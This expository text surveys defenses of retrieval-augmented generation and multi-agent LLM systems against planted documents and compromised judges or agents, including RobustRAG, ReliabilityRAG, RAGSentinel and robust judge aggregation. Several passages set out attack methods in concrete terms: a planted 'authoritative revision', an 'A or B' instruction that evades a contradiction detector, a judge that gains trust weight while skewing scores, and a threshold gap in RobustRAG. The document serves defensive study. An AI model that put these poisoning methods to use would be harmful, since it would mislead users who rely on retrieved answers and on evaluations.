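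A planted document can mislead a model without giving it instructions. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) describes an attack in which the document first confirms the correct answer and then presents a false one as an authoritative revision. The attack succeeded on 79% and 78% of the questions the system had previously answered correctly in two collections, and on 38% in a third. It succeeded on 50% to 75% of questions against InstructRAG, a defense that teaches the model to reason about which documents are useful.

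### Reading each document alone

Xiang and colleagues' defense, RobustRAG, prevents planted documents from affecting how the model reads honest ones. Its simpler version works as follows.

1. Ask the model to answer the question from each document separately, or to reply "I don't know" if the document doesn't help.
2. Extract the keywords from each answer and count how many answers contain each one. A word counts once per answer, however often the answer repeats it.
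3. Discard the keywords whose count is below a threshold.
4. Give the model the question and the remaining keywords, without any documents, and ask for a final answer.

Suppose a model answers the question "Which mountain is the highest?" from ten documents, two of which are planted. Of the eight honest documents, five lead to the answer "Everest", one to "K2" and two to "I don't know". A word is kept only if at least three answers contain it. If both planted documents lead to "Fuji", that word has a count of 2 and is dropped. If they lead to "K2" instead, its count rises to 3, so the model has to choose between "Everest" and "K2". The attacker can't remove "Everest" or add a word that no honest answer contains.

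The certificate uses this limit to run the last step on every list of keywords the attacker could produce, here "Everest" alone and "Everest" with "K2", and records the worst answer. If the model answers "Everest" both times, the result is safe whatever the planted documents contain. For multiple-choice questions, a simple vote is enough, and the certificate only has to check that the correct answer leads among the honest documents by more than the number of planted documents.

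The threshold has to exceed the number of planted documents. Xiang and colleagues' default for short answers is the lower of 3 and one fifth of the number of documents that gave an answer. With ten documents this is at most 2, so two planted documents can always get "Fuji" onto the list. One is enough if five or fewer documents give an answer. The certification procedure in the paper misses these cases because it tries only words from honest answers. If the program used in the experiments has the same gap, some of the guaranteed figures below may be too high.

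Keyword counts lose much of the detail in long answers, so a second version combines the documents one word at a time (strictly, one token, which can be part of a word). For each document, the model calculates the probability of every next word, and RobustRAG adds up each word's probabilities across the documents. Suppose "Everest" gets a total of 5.5 from the honest documents and "K2" gets 0.9. Each planted document can add at most 1 to the total for "K2", so two of them reduce the lead from 4.6 to no less than 2.6. When the lead is below a chosen margin, RobustRAG can use the word the model would write without any documents. The attacker can then sometimes control which of two known words is used, and the certificate accounts for both possibilities through the rest of the answer.

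### What the certificate covers

The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the whole system, writes anything and places the planted documents at any rank. It assumes a limit on the number of planted documents, which was one in ten in the main experiments. The next table gives the results for keyword counts with Mistral-7B when the attack is a planted instruction. Biographies are scored out of 100, and the other results are percentages.

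| Task | All documents read together, under attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, under attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 5% | 71% | 72% | 38% |
| General questions | 8% | 61% | 62% | 26% |
| Biographies | 29 | 65 | 65 | 47 |

The guaranteed figures are much lower than those under attack because they cover every possible planted document, not just the one used in the attack. They describe performance on a set of test questions. An operator can't calculate the certificate the same way for a new question, because the procedure needs the correct answer and documents known to be clean.

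Another reason for the low guarantees is that many honest documents don't contain the answer. In search results for similar test questions, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025, *ReliabilityRAG*) found the correct answer word for word in only 26% of the documents for news questions and 31% for general ones. Eight honest documents may therefore supply only two or three correct votes, which two planted documents can match or nearly match. The earlier guarantees for one-off choices assumed that every honest source reports the correct answer.

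RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), which proposes a competing defense, reports that attacks on RobustRAG succeeded 73% to 80% of the time in one set of tests. This doesn't necessarily contradict RobustRAG's certificate, which applies only up to a set number of planted documents.

### Looking for documents that agree

In ReliabilityRAG, Shen and colleagues also have the model answer from each document alone, but they use the answers to decide which documents to trust. A second, smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks any that contradict each other. ReliabilityRAG then finds the largest set of documents whose answers are all consistent with each other and gives the original text of those documents to the language model. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked documents.

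Suppose documents 1, 2 and 3 are honest and documents 4 and 5 support the same false answer. The detector flags document 4 as contradicting all three honest documents, but flags document 5 as contradicting only document 3. The sets {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} are then both free of flagged contradictions, and ReliabilityRAG chooses {1, 2, 3} because document 3 ranks above document 5. If documents 3 and 5 had swapped ranks, it would have chosen the set with the planted document.

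The two research groups disagree about whether ranks deserve this trust. Xiang and colleagues ignore ranks because attackers can manipulate them. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent more than two decades making it hard for attackers to reach the top results.

Finding the largest consistent set is NP-hard, as is choosing which honest sets to protect. For short lists, though, a computer can check every subset in milliseconds, since ten documents have 1,024 subsets and twenty have about a million. Answering from each document separately takes longer than this search. With Mistral-7B and ten documents, the median time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

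If the detector never errs and every honest document gives a consistent answer, ReliabilityRAG selects exactly the honest documents whenever they are a majority. Shen and colleagues' main theorem allows for errors, but assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are planted and that the detector's error rates stay below two limits. Under these assumptions, the probability that a planted document gets into the chosen set falls exponentially as the number of documents grows.

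The theorem sets strict limits on the detector's errors. With ten documents, two of them planted, one choice of the theorem's constants allows the detector to find false contradictions between honest answers about 3% of the time and to miss contradictions between honest and planted answers about 23% of the time. With fifty documents, the limit on false contradictions drops to 0.6%. The detector scored 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests differ from the task here, but the scores give little reason to think the detector meets the limits.

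The proof also assumes that the detector's errors are independent. An attacker can break this assumption with one well-chosen answer. Honest documents tend to say the same thing, so if the detector misses the contradiction between that answer and one of them, it will probably miss the others too.

ReliabilityRAG lost little accuracy in tests with one planted instruction among ten documents. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, with biographies scored out of 100.

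| Task and method | No attack | Planted document ranked first | Planted document ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, all documents together | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| Questions, RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| Biographies, all documents together | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies, RobustRAG (keywords) | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
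| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

For longer lists, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random pairs from 50 documents, have the model answer from each pair and check the answers for consistency. Each document is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked above it. The method still performed fairly well when 40% of the documents were planted, but these were all at the bottom of the list. By the weighting formula, those 20 documents together have less than 4% of the total sampling weight, while the top document alone has 10%.

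Shen and colleagues calculate a guarantee of about 98% for an example where planted documents have 10% of the weight. This requires a rule that works even when nearly half of the pairs contain a planted document, and they prove that such a rule works only for a perfect detector. If the rule works only when up to a fifth of the pairs contain one, as in the theorem that allows for errors, the same formula gives a guarantee of less than 1%.

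### Attacks on the newer defenses

Shen and colleagues tested their method against an attack designed to exploit it. If the correct answer is A and the attacker wants B, the planted document contains an instruction to answer "A or B", which the detector rarely flags as contradicting A. When the planted document ranked first among 50, it got into the chosen set for 72% of questions, compared with 61% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually answered A when given the chosen documents together.

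A more dangerous document could be harmless when read alone and corrupt the answer only when other documents are present. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover this. RobustRAG isn't vulnerable when it reads each document separately, because the model never sees a planted document alongside an honest one. ReliabilityRAG gives up this protection in its last step to produce much better long answers.

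*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the geometric median, a rule from distributed training, to documents. A separate language model reads the question with and without each document, and the difference between its internal states shows how the document would influence an answer. RAGSentinel removes what these differences have in common, uses the geometric median to find the center of what remains, and discards documents whose differences point away from that center. It keeps at most half of the documents (rounded up), even when there is no attack.

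Quan and colleagues prove that no planted document survives if honest documents are a majority, point in similar directions and are clearly separated from planted ones. The last condition assumes much of what a defense has to achieve. Their three adaptive attackers know every step of the method but have no access to the encoder. An operator can use any standard open model as the encoder, so an attacker might guess which one it is and test documents on his own copy. The results don't show how well the defense works against an attacker who knows the encoder.

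*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares combinations of documents instead of single documents. It converts each combination into a vector and chooses the one whose vector is closest to those of more than half of all the combinations. With 20% of the documents planted, the paper reports 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on one collection of questions.

The method needs more than half of the combinations to be free of planted documents. Ten documents form 45 pairs. If two documents are planted, 28 pairs are clean, but if three are planted, only 21 are. With combinations of three, even two planted documents are too many. Larger combinations therefore reduce the number of planted documents the method can withstand.

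Tan and colleagues' certificate limits how far an attacker can move the resulting vector, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. A small shift may still change the answer, because "The app is safe" and "the app is not safe" can have similar vectors.

Security researchers have often broken defenses that passed their original tests. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) cites several such cases in image recognition, including one study that defeated all ten detection methods it examined. It reports the same pattern for a layered RAG defense, which an attacker who knew the design could evade without any optimization.

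### Questions that need several documents

Isolation works poorly when no single document contains the whole answer. If a user asks which country an app's maker is based in, one page might name the maker and another might say where that company has its offices. The model answers "I don't know" when it reads either page alone, so RobustRAG ignores both. ReliabilityRAG reads the remaining documents together at the end, but in its experiments it first removed every document that led to "I don't know", so it would also discard both pages.

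Reading documents in groups helps only if the documents containing the needed facts end up in the same group. If the model answered from each of the 45 possible pairs, only one pair would contain both facts, while 17 would contain at least one of two planted documents. The correct answer could then lose a vote by 17 to 1, because voting relies on several sources repeating the same answer.

Xiang and colleagues limit RobustRAG to questions that a single passage can answer. They suggest splitting harder questions into simple ones and defending each separately. Each step would then need enough honest documents of its own. If each of three steps is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 73% of the time. An attacker also has more places to interfere, since a false answer to the first question misdirects the next search.

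### Panels of judges and agents

Developers also use language models as judges to score other models' answers, often averaging several judges' scores. One compromised judge can shift this average, so *RoPoLL* (2026) replaces it with a robust estimate. The median and the trimmed mean limit a single judge's influence, as they did with the thermometers.

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, test such rules for a network that pays computers according to the quality of their models' answers. They work for DGrid AI, a company in this field. In their tests, compromised judges add random noise, raise scores, lower them, or make large changes only occasionally. The median and trimmed mean of the judges' scores followed a measure of true quality more closely than the plain average did. However, these attackers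 use fixed strategies that don't adapt to the rule.

Tian and colleagues also try trust weights that depend on how far a judge is from the consensus. After each score, the rule multiplies the judge's weight by

1 + λ(0.5 − d),

where d is the distance from the consensus divided by 10 and λ sets the speed of learning. An adaptive attacker can exploit this easily, because a judge loses trust only when its score is more than five points off. If the consensus is 6 and the attacker always reports 9, his weight keeps rising. Honest judges gain weight faster, but every weight has the same maximum, so he can eventually catch up with them.

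Even honest judges can be wrong in the same direction. Tian and colleagues found that, on certain tasks, some judges tended to give better answers lower scores. If most of a panel does this, rewarding agreement makes the problem worse.

Agents that exchange messages before deciding also face the Byzantine generals problem. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) combined eight honest agents, all running the same model, with one to four Byzantine ones. The attackers rarely got the group to accept an invalid value, but they often prevented it from agreeing. Groups frequently failed to agree even without attackers, and the experiment covered only one attack strategy.

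*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports much greater resistance, with networks of seven agents maintaining consensus on school mathematics problems despite up to six malicious agents, far beyond the classical limit of one third. A vote can't achieve this, because six attackers could all give the same wrong answer. The classical problem of getting honest agents to agree also no longer applies when only one agent is honest. The result is still plausible for mathematics, where an honest agent can check a solution instead of trusting the agent that proposed it. It gives no reason to expect the same resistance when agents report facts that the others can't verify.

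*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that classical guarantees don't apply to language-model agents, partly because their answers vary at random and their misbehavior develops gradually. The classical results already let a Byzantine source do anything at any time, so gradual misbehavior isn't an obstacle. Random variation is a greater difficulty, because two honest agents may give different answers to the same question. The survey's most serious objection is that one compromised agent can infect others through its messages, so the number of attackers can pass any limit set in advance.

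Having all agents answer before they see each other's answers would block this route, as isolation does for documents, but the agents could no longer correct each other. Other systems keep the discussion and limit each agent's influence. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes an earlier system that weights votes by reputation, which an attacker can build up through good behavior. Another system gave more weight to agents that reported high confidence, but a dishonest agent can claim to be certain.

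*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) therefore has the receiving agent judge how much confidence an answer deserves. The paper's conclusion that Byzantine agents can't manipulate this judgment is too strong, because the attacker writes the text that the receiver evaluates. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested ten judge models against 15 ways of manipulating a judge through the text it evaluates and found no model family that resisted them all.

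### Whether copies count as separate sources

It is safer to count seven copies of one model as one source, as with several accounts that belong to one person. A planted text that fools one copy will probably fool the others, even if nobody has tampered with any of the copies.

Running copies of one model with different random choices or instructions may remove some accidental errors, but it doesn't remove a weakness they all share. Using different models is better, though they aren't independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. If a question has three wrong answers and each model picks one of them at random, they agree a third of the time. The paper found that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so for models from the same developer or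 with the same architecture.

More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. A panel of the best available models may therefore make fewer mistakes per judge, but the other judges may be less likely to correct a mistake when one occurs. Part of the agreement may arise because better models tend to choose wrong answers that are closer to the truth, but shared errors weaken a majority vote whatever their cause.

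For numerical scores, a simple formula shows how much correlation costs. If n judges have equally large errors and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of additional judges can raise this above 2. The formula describes ordinary errors. An attacker who looks for a text that fools most of the panel can make the correlation higher on exactly the answers he cares about.
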